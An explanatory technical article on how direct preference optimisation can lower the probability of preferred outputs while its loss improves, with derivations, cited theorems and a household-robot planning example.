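# Failure modes of direct preference optimisation in training language and embodied agents

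## Preference training and agents that plan

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a trained language model to favour the better of two outputs. Each training example holds a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected output, and training widens the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the two outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers of open models adopted DPO within months. Researchers have since applied it to agents, where the model's output is the next action a robot or program should take.

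A well-documented weakness of DPO is that its loss, the number that training pushes down, can improve while both outputs in a training pair become less probable. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. The probability they lose goes to some third output that is in no training pair.

### How a language model assigns a probability to a sequence

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. Given a context $x$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

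$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given a context.

Multiplying many token probabilities quickly produces a tiny number, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. An output of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5 has probability 0.34. In natural logarithms that is −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.05 − 0.69 = −1.07, and the last token accounts for most of the total. The probabilities of all possible outputs to a given context add up to one, so lowering the probability of one output raises the combined probability of the others.

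### From imitation to comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a policy. The trainer collects demonstrations, which are examples of good behaviour, and minimises $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for each. This raises the probability of every token in the demonstration given the tokens before it. Other outputs lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one, and the data does not identify which of them are bad.

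Imitation alone limits what a model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should favour the rare high-quality examples in its training data when it writes code. They also point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. For agents, *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a household robot trained only on safe demonstrations learns what to do at a dangerous moment but not what to avoid, because the data never include the unsafe alternative. In the paper's experiments, such a model tended to apply safe behaviours out of context.

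RLHF learns from comparisons. People pick the better of two outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to score outputs in a way that predicts their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring outputs. This works, but it is demanding to run. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classic version keeps four models in memory at once, where DPO needs two, and must generate fresh outputs throughout training. DPO trains the policy on the comparisons without a reward model or newly generated outputs.

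### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every output has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The chance that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is then

$$p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

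Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters.

The second ingredient is the goal that RLHF sets for the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

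The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, usually taken after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. The divergence is how much more log-probability the policy gives an output than the reference model does, averaged over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of outputs it learned from, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

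This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator added up to one over all outputs. It does not, but dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. The leftover term, $-\log Z(x)$, does not depend on the policy and so has no bearing on which policy is best. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide, which gives the optimum:

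$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every text the model could write. The trick in DPO is to avoid needing it. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

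The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Putting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

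The expression in the inner square brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the preferred output's log-probability has risen, relative to the reference model, than the rejected output's. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin is initially zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update pushes the preferred output's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

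The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for outputs that training has made more probable than they were in the reference model, and negative for those it has made less probable. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written this way after subtracting a term that depends only on the prompt. But their proof concerns a reward defined for every output, while a single training pair gives information only about the difference in reward between two outputs.

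Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference model. For the policy to predict a preference with 90% confidence, $\beta$ times the margin has to reach 2.2. At $\beta=0.5$, the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the other's must be 81 times its value under the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, it must be about 3.5 billion times that value. Spread over two answers of 300 tokens each, even the larger shift is less than 4% per token. Over two ten-token actions, it is a factor of three per token.

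DPO did well in the original experiments, which used models of up to six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF. Developers still use the method. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a close relative. Lambert thinks DPO produces solid models but not the best ones, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that could produce better ones.

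### A model as a planner

An embodied agent perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world. A language model, or a vision-language model that reads images as well as text, can serve as its planner. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, with 161 household tasks in a physics simulator and 388 safety risks among them. At each step, the model's context contains the instruction, images of the room from several cameras, a list of objects it can handle, a few worked examples and the history of its actions. The model replies with one of 18 named skills, such as OPEN, WIPE or TOGGLE_OFF, and the objects to apply it to. The simulator carries out the action, and the next context includes new images and the updated history. This repeats until the model outputs DONE or runs out of steps. The sequence of contexts and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory. The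 reference plans in IS-Bench have 2 to 15 steps.

A small program called a parser extracts the action from the model's text and passes it to the simulator. Lee and colleagues' prompt for the same benchmark requires the model to return one structured object containing an action and the reasoning for it. DPO treats that reply like any other output, as a string of tokens with a probability, so the derivation above applies unchanged. But a string can fail as an action in ways that an ordinary answer cannot, such as having the wrong syntax or naming an object that is not in the room. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on expert trajectories, adds that two actions in a pair may differ in surface form as well as in the decision they express; the loss responds to both differences.

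A vision-language-action model outputs motor commands, whereas a planner outputs a step such as "wipe the fan" and leaves the arm's movement to another controller. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes these policies as transforming random noise, step by step, into a chunk of consecutive actions. The robot executes the first few actions, and then the model generates a new chunk. Such a policy has no token probabilities to add up, so DPO needs an adapted loss to train it.

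### The running fan

In one IS-Bench task, an agent must clean the dust off an electric fan, which is running, using a paper towel and water from the sink. Lee and colleagues' untrained planner turned on the tap, soaked the towel and then proposed to wipe the fan. The reasoning it generated was correct that the towel was wet, the fan was dusty and wiping would remove the dust. Wiping would have met the formal goal, which mentions only dust, but it would also have put a wet towel on a running appliance, breaking the benchmark's rule that appliances must be turned off before cleaning. A safety check stopped the action, and after a hint the same model proposed turning the fan off.

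Reduced to its essentials, a robot holding a wet cloth in front of a running fan has these options:

- **Preferred:** turn the fan off.
- **Rejected:** wipe the fan.
- **Anything else:** every other string the model could write, such as soaking the cloth again, opening a cupboard, declaring the task done, or text that the parser cannot read.

Wiping is the right action one step later, once the fan is off, so the model has to learn from this pair that wiping is wrong in this context, not that it is wrong in general.

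### Likelihood displacement

Suppose the reference model wipes the fan 60% of the time and turns it off 30% of the time. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Turn the fan off | Wipe the fan | Anything else | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.5 | 0.49 |
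| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.908 | 4.5 | 0.49 |

Policies A and B have the same margin and the same loss, because in both, turning the fan off is 45 times as probable as wiping it. Policy A is what the trainer wanted. Policy B has also almost stopped wiping running fans, but it turns the fan off less than a third as often as it did before training, and nine times in ten it takes an action that is not in the preference pair.

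Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers the preference loss but leaves the average log-probability of the preferred outputs below its starting value, and they apply the same test to a single pair. They credit six earlier papers from 2024 (first authors Pal, Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu) with observing that the probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs tend to fall together during training. Those papers offered various explanations, and Razin and colleagues dispute several of them.

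Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. In one of their experiments, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" sharply more probable. For the robot, displacement would be benign if the probability went to the same command with a differently worded reason, since the robot would still turn the fan off. It would be catastrophic if the probability went to holding the running fan under the tap, an action that can be expressed with the benchmark's list of skills.

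## Why both probabilities can fall while the loss improves

### What the loss leaves open

In the running-fan example, two policies had the same loss although one turned the fan off ten times as often as the other. Many policies can share a loss in this way. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred output a probability of 0.5, the rejected one 0.3 and a third one 0.2, and training changes these to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The margin is then ln 3.6, about 1.28, and at $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.631.

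The loss stays the same if we multiply the first two probabilities by a common factor $k$ and give the third output the remainder, because $\log k$ cancels in the margin. With $k=0.1$, the probabilities become 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93. The factor can be anything from just above zero to 1.43, at which point the first two outputs take up all the probability. The preferred output can therefore have any probability from almost zero to 0.857 while the loss remains 0.631.

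Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version. Starting from any policy that minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all outputs in the data for each prompt by a common factor, spread the remaining probability over the other outputs in any way, and still have a policy that minimises the loss. A better optimiser cannot remove this freedom. Data that covered every possible output would remove it, since probabilities must add up to one, but a typical preference dataset has two outputs per prompt.

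*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for a margin to grow. Both probabilities can rise, with the preferred one rising faster; both can fall, with the preferred one falling more slowly; or the rejected one can fall while the preferred one holds steady or rises. Chen and colleagues regard the third as the natural goal for a model that has already been through SFT. DPO rewards all three equally, so the outcome depends on how a gradient step moves the probabilities.

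### If every output had its own score

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each output and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. If training could adjust each output's score separately, a gradient step would raise the preferred output's score by some small amount $\delta$, lower the rejected output's score by the same amount and leave the third output's score unchanged, because the sum cancels out of the margin.

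With the reference probabilities above, the logarithm of the total grows by $0.5\delta-0.3\delta=0.2\delta$. Subtracting this from each score change gives the changes in log-probability: $+0.8\delta$ for the preferred output, $-1.2\delta$ for the rejected one and $-0.2\delta$ for the third. In general,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx\big(1-\pi(y^+\mid x)+\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)\,\delta$$

The bracket is never negative, so the preferred output's probability cannot fall. This also holds for large steps. The preferred output's exponentiated score grows by a factor of $e^\delta$, and no other output's grows by more, so the total cannot grow by more than $e^\delta$ either. A single pair can therefore cause displacement only if the scores of different outputs are linked.

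### What a shared hidden state changes

A language model's token scores are linked because they all depend on the same hidden state, a list of numbers, usually thousands long, that the network computes from the context. The model also stores an output vector of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Changing the hidden state therefore changes every token's score at once.

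A model with a two-dimensional hidden state and three one-token outputs is enough to show the consequence. Training changes only the hidden state, which starts at (0.17, 0.35).

| Output | Output vector | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (2, 1) | 0.4 | +2 | −0.8 |
| Rejected | (2, −1) | 0.2 | −2 | −4.8 |
| Other | (−2, 3) | 0.4 | +6 | +3.2 |

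The margin grows fastest when the hidden state moves along the difference between the preferred and rejected output vectors, (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2). Each output's score changes by the inner product of its vector with (0, 2). The average change, weighted by probability, is 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.8. Subtracting this average from each change in score gives the last column, which shows the proportional change in probability for a very small step. The margin improves by 4 units, but the preferred output loses probability because its score rises by 2, which is less than the average.

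The gradient's direction stays the same, so the hidden state moves in a straight line. At (0.17, 0.85), the three probabilities are 0.26, 0.05 and 0.70, and the loss at $\beta=0.1$ has fallen from 0.693 to 0.644. At (0.17, 2.35), the loss is 0.513 and the third output has 98% of the probability. The updates shrink only slightly over this path because DPO weights each one by $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{margin})$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.40.

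This happens because the vectors for the preferred and rejected outputs share their first entry, 2, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only the direction in which they differ remains, and the third output lies further along that direction than the preferred one does. As an invented example, suppose the three tokens are "No", "Never" and "Yes", and that the first entry represents negation and the second mildness. Training "No" over "Never" then makes the hidden state milder without increasing negation, so the probability of "Yes" rises.

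Razin and colleagues prove that if training instead freezes the hidden state and changes only the output vectors, the preferred token never loses probability when training on a single pair of one-token outputs. Their formula has the same bracket as the one for separate scores, multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), Ren and Sutherland had suggested that displacement is caused by a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the rejected token moves probability mainly to tokens that are already probable. They found this effect with a frozen hidden state, but the proof shows that the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs the squeeze in that setting. Squeezing therefore cannot be the whole cause of displacement, though it may still play a part in a full network.

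The calculation extends to every parameter of a network. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$. A theorem by Chen and colleagues, applied to DPO, then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\;\propto\;\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$$

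where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product and $t$ is training time. The preferred output falls whenever the inner product is larger than the squared length of its own gradient. In the example, $g^+=(1.6,-0.4)$ and $g^-=(1.6,-2.4)$, so the right-hand side is 2.72 − 3.52 = −0.8, as in the table. An inner product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so the preferred output can fall only when the rejected output's gradient is the longer of the two. Chen and colleagues find that the two gradients usually point in broadly similar directions during fine-tuning, which is the condition for this kind of interference.

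### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues worked out which properties of a model make the preferred output's probability fall. They assume "unconstrained features", meaning that training can change the hidden state for each context as if it were a separate parameter. Training also changes the output vectors. In a real network, shared weights compute all the hidden states, so a step taken for one context also changes the hidden states for others. The theorems also assume very small steps, and they give only the direction of change at one moment, not where training ends.

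**Theorem 1** covers one pair of one-token outputs. Let $W_z$ be the output vector of token $z$, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. In its full form,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)=c\Big[m-(1-\pi^++\pi^-)\,\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle-\sum_{z\ne y^+,y^-}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle\Big]$$

Here $c$ is positive and $m$ is never negative. Two things can turn the bracket negative: similarity between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, and probable third tokens whose vectors point along $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. In the three-vector example, $m$ is 4 and each of these terms subtracts 2.4, which again leaves −0.8. Without the third token's term, the preferred token's probability would have risen. If training also updates the output vectors, $m$ gains a term proportional to the squared length of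 the hidden state. That term is only 0.12 at the start of the example, so the preferred token's probability still falls.

**Theorem 2** identifies the tokens that gain. For every token $z$ outside the pair,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=c\,\big[\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle+\text{a term that is the same for every such }z\big]$$

The token that gains most in log-probability is the one whose output vector lies furthest along the difference vector, which is the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's. Output vectors are known to encode meaning, but this difference may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. Razin and colleagues split the difference into a part parallel to the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer in all six combinations of model and token pair they measured. For Llama-3-8B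 trained on "Yes" over "No", it had a length of 0.71, against 0.49 for the parallel part. For Gemma-2B trained on "No" over "Never", the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16. This makes it plausible that probability can go to unrelated or opposite tokens, though the ratio of the lengths does not predict how far the preferred token's probability falls. The Gemma pair had the smallest fall of the six.

**Theorem 3** extends the analysis to outputs of many tokens. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden state just before token $k$ of the preferred output, and $h^-_{k}$ the same for the rejected output. In addition to the effects in Theorem 1, the preferred output's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

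$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

The first sum covers every pair of positions with one in the preferred output and one in the rejected output. The second covers pairs of positions within the preferred output. The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions at the two positions. If the same token comes next at both positions, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 each time with the other 0.5 on the same alternative, the coefficient is +0.5. Pushing the token down in the rejected output then also pushes it down in the preferred one. If the token that comes next at one position is instead the alternative at the other, the coefficient is −0.5, and pushing down the token in the rejected output pushes up the one in the preferred output.

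Razin and colleagues measured these coefficients for three models on two preference datasets and found that, on average, over 69% were positive. Similar hidden states therefore usually mean a stronger downward push. Their CHES score, used to screen training pairs, sets all the coefficients to one. The theorem assumes that the two outputs have different first tokens. If they share an opening, as two commands in the same structured format would, the first token at which they differ is treated as the first. It is harder to predict which long outputs gain probability. Razin and colleagues derive a formula, but the signs of its coefficients vary too much for them to say in general whether those outputs will be good or bad.

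### Training on one prompt and one token

To test whether displacement needs a complicated cause, Razin and colleagues used a very simple setup. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and the answer was a single word. After one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, with $\beta=0.1$. They repeated this ten times for each model and pair of answers, with randomly chosen prompts. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training cannot explain the results. At least five runs remained in each case.

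The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two training steps, averaged over runs. The last column lists the tokens whose probability rose most on average between the start and step 100. "Variants" are the separate tokens that models often have for the same word with and without a capital letter or a space in front.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Main gainers by step 100 |
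|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes"; "Yes" itself, up 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" itself, up 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" itself, up 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" itself, up 0.86 |

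The preferred token's probability fell sharply at some point in every case, with a single example, a single token and models of up to eight billion parameters. But in four of the six cases, the token was on average more probable at the end of training, at step 100, than before DPO began. Its probability had risen, dropped at some point, and either recovered or stopped falling before it reached its starting level. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so those four cases do not count as displacement on average. The experiments are good evidence that the preferred output's probability can fall while the loss improves, but weaker evidence about its probability at the end of training.

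Such recoveries are consistent with Theorem 1. The upward term $m$ grows with the squared length of the hidden state when the output vectors can train. In the three-vector example, if the output vectors started training once the hidden state had reached (0.17, 2.35), the preferred token's rate would change from −3.9 to +1.5.

The movement towards opposite meanings was also mostly temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by step 5 in all eight stable runs, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, a variant of "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. With IPO, a method related to DPO that pulls the margin towards a fixed target, "Yes" gained 0.50 by step 25 in all ten runs, but a variant of "no" had replaced it by step 100. The effect was slight in Gemma-2B after SFT, where the clearest gain for a word of agreement was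 0.13 for "Yeah", in one run of ten. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" moved probability only to other ways of writing "yes".

The early phase can still do harm. An ordinary DPO run passes over each pair only once or a few times, so no pair gets 100 consecutive steps in which to recover.

### Competing explanations

Razin and colleagues compare their results with several causes proposed in earlier work. Tajwar and colleagues suggested that a model with too little capacity to separate the outputs in its data would have to lower their probabilities together. But Llama-3-8B showed some of the largest falls, even though an eight-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn one preference between two tokens. The same experiments rule out long outputs and large datasets as necessary causes.

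More data can still make things worse. In a further theorem for one-token outputs, Razin and colleagues calculate how a second pair, with prompt $\tilde x$, preferred token $\tilde y^+$ and rejected token $\tilde y^-$, affects the preferred token of the first. The effect is proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^+]-\mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^-]+\pi(\tilde y^-\mid x)-\pi(\tilde y^+\mid x)\Big)\,\langle h_x,h_{\tilde x}\rangle$$

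where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. Hidden states of different prompts nearly always had positive inner products in their measurements, so the large bracket decides the sign. It is usually negative when one pair prefers the token that the other rejects. A household robot's data will contain such cases by design, since wiping the fan is the wrong action in one context and the right one in a nearly identical context. Less obviously, a second pair can do damage without any contradiction. If its preferred token is more probable than its rejected one under the first prompt, training on it raises that token there too, at the expense of the right answer.

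Tajwar and colleagues and, separately, Pal and colleagues also attributed displacement to pairs whose two outputs are too similar. This is the best-supported explanation, and Theorems 1 and 3 state it precisely in terms of output vectors and hidden states. However, similarity in wording is a poor predictor of displacement. Pal and colleagues found displacement in controlled settings with pairs that differ by only a few edits, but Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits did not predict it on general preference data.

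The remaining candidate cause is the SFT that normally comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues attribute this proposal to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' *From r to Q\** (2024), and they repeated their single-prompt experiment on models without SFT to test it. The preferred token's probability still fell at some point in every case, so SFT is not necessary for the fall. SFT did change the size of the falls, but not in a consistent direction. For OLMo-1B, with "Yes" preferred over "No", the largest fall was 0.15 without SFT and 0.69 with it. For Llama-3-8B, with "Sure" preferred over "Yes", it was 0.99 without SFT and 0.59 with it. In those Llama runs, a variant of "certain" held most of the probability at step 25, but "Sure" had regained almost all of it by step 100.

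SFT may matter in some models because it affects the length of $g^+$. A model that already predicts an output well has a short gradient for it, because token probabilities near one can barely rise. SFT on the preferred outputs therefore shortens $g^+$, and the preferred output's probability can fall only if $g^+$ is shorter than $g^-$.

### Why some fall is normal

SFT also matters for a statistical reason, which does not depend on how the network works. Draw an output from the reference model and measure how much the trained policy has changed its log-probability. The average over all such draws is

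$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\;\le\;0$$

This is the KL divergence from the RLHF penalty with its two models swapped. Once training changes the policy, the average log-probability the policy assigns to the reference model's outputs is therefore always below its starting value. The same is true of the ideal policy that RLHF aims for.

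SFT commonly trains the reference model on the preferred outputs. If that training works well, the preferred outputs resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability should fall under any preference training that changes the policy. A modest decline from the starting value during training is therefore not a sign of failure.

The conclusion is weaker when the reference model wrote both outputs of each pair. The identity then covers the two outputs together, and the preferred one can rise if the rejected one falls far enough. If $M$ is the average margin over such pairs, the average change for the preferred outputs is

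$$\frac{M}{2}-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

which is negative only if the divergence exceeds half the margin. This applies to new pairs drawn in the same way. The pairs in the training set can do better, since training acts on them directly.

The identity also does not determine how large a fall is acceptable. Of the two policies at the start of this section, the one that raises the probability of the preferred output to 0.6 has an average change in log-probability of −0.16, and the one that lowers it to 0.06 has an average change of −1.77. Both satisfy the identity, but only the first is desirable.

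### Outputs that win less often than the model predicts

A preferred output's probability can also fall because the output is mediocre and may have beaten one poor alternative but lost to several better ones. Kim and colleagues explain this by comparing two quantities. An output's true winning probability is the chance that a judge prefers it to an opponent drawn from the data for the same prompt. Its implied winning probability is the same chance calculated from the preferences that DPO's implicit rewards predict. They prove that one gradient step raises the output's probability if the true winning probability is higher than the implied one and lowers it if the true one is lower, by an amount proportional to the gap.

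At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the model implies a 50% chance of winning for every output. The probability of an output that wins one comparison in four will therefore fall at first, even though that output is preferred in one of its pairs. If an output wins three in four, its probability will rise until the model implies a 75% chance of winning. A trainer should want both changes, because they bring the implied chance of winning closer to the actual win rate.

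Applied to a single pair, the theorem conflicts with the three-vector example. The preferred output has won its only comparison, so its winning probability in the data is 100%. The model's implied probability is always lower, so the theorem predicts that the preferred output's implicit reward always rises. The conflict arises because the proof updates each output's implicit reward using only that output's own gradient. It omits the term $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$, through which updating one output also changes the other. The theorem therefore describes the data's direct effect on each output, which can differ from the net change.

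An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the effect of training on one pair can differ from that of training on many. For each of 64 prompts, they collected a preferred and a rejected answer written by GPT-4o, an unrelated answer, and a lightly edited version of the preferred one. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more probable and the rejected one less, as the theorem predicts. The unrelated answer's probability hardly changed, but the edited version became noticeably more probable, although it was not in any training pair. After one step on all the pairs together, many of the preferred answers became less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarity in meaning, because an update for one answer also changes the probability of related answers elsewhere in the data.

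## How the failure shows in a planning agent, and what to measure

### Why a plan is more exposed than a chat reply

When training lowers the probability of a good chat answer, much of that probability may go to paraphrases, and the user notices nothing. A planner has far fewer acceptable outputs. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) tested planners in a simulated house that accepts eight verbs, such as "find", "pick up" and "open", each followed by an object. Most commands also have preconditions. For example, the agent can pick up an object only if its hand is empty and the object is within reach. Most strings the model could write are therefore useless as actions, and most well-formed commands would fail at any given moment.

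How much this matters depends on the program around the model. LoTa-Bench, the text-only benchmark that Wang and colleagues extended, scores a list of executable commands and runs the most probable one, so malformed text never reaches the simulator. Wang and colleagues let the model write freely, so it can produce commands that the simulator cannot carry out. A fixed list rules out those commands but still allows dangerous ones. Preference pairs may not discourage malformed text. *Agentic-DPO*, for instance, discards candidate actions that fail to parse before forming its pairs.

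Small error rates also compound over a plan. If a planner outputs a valid action with probability $p$ at each of $T$ independent steps and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the plan without error with probability $p^T$. Lowering $p$ from 99% to 95% reduces the share of error-free runs from 96% to 81% over four steps, and from 82% to 36% over 20 steps. Wang and colleagues' task types range from four steps on average (examining an object under a lamp) to about 18 (heating something and putting it away), so damage that is barely visible on the short tasks could cause frequent failures on the long ones.

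Neither assumption holds exactly. Real planners often recover, because the simulator reports that an action failed and the planner can try another, so the calculation is too pessimistic. But errors also cause further errors. *MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a known result that mistakes in imitation learning can grow with the square of the plan's length. One mistake can put the agent in a situation that no demonstration covers, so every later step may go wrong too. If each step has a 1% chance of being the first mistake, and every step after that mistake is wrong, a 20-step run contains 2.0 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent. A 40-step run contains 7.2.

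One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows such a chain. A planner trained only with SFT had to put a washed plate in the fridge. It tried to pick up a plate before finding one, later tried to put down a plate it was not holding, and never recovered.

### When displacement leaves behaviour unchanged

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token. Wang and colleagues did so by setting the sampling temperature to 0. Under greedy decoding, behaviour changes only if another action becomes more probable than the current one. The probability of a preferred action can fall from 0.97 to 0.55 and the robot will still carry it out every time. If the program instead samples actions in proportion to their probability, the same fall raises the share of other actions at that step from 3% to 45%.

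In the running-fan example, policy B turned the fan off with probability 0.09, and nearly all the remaining probability went to actions outside the preference pair. If that remaining probability is spread over thousands of different strings, turning the fan off may be the most probable single action. A greedy planner would then behave better than the reference model, which wipes the fan. If most of the remaining probability is on holding the fan under the tap, a greedy planner will do that every time.

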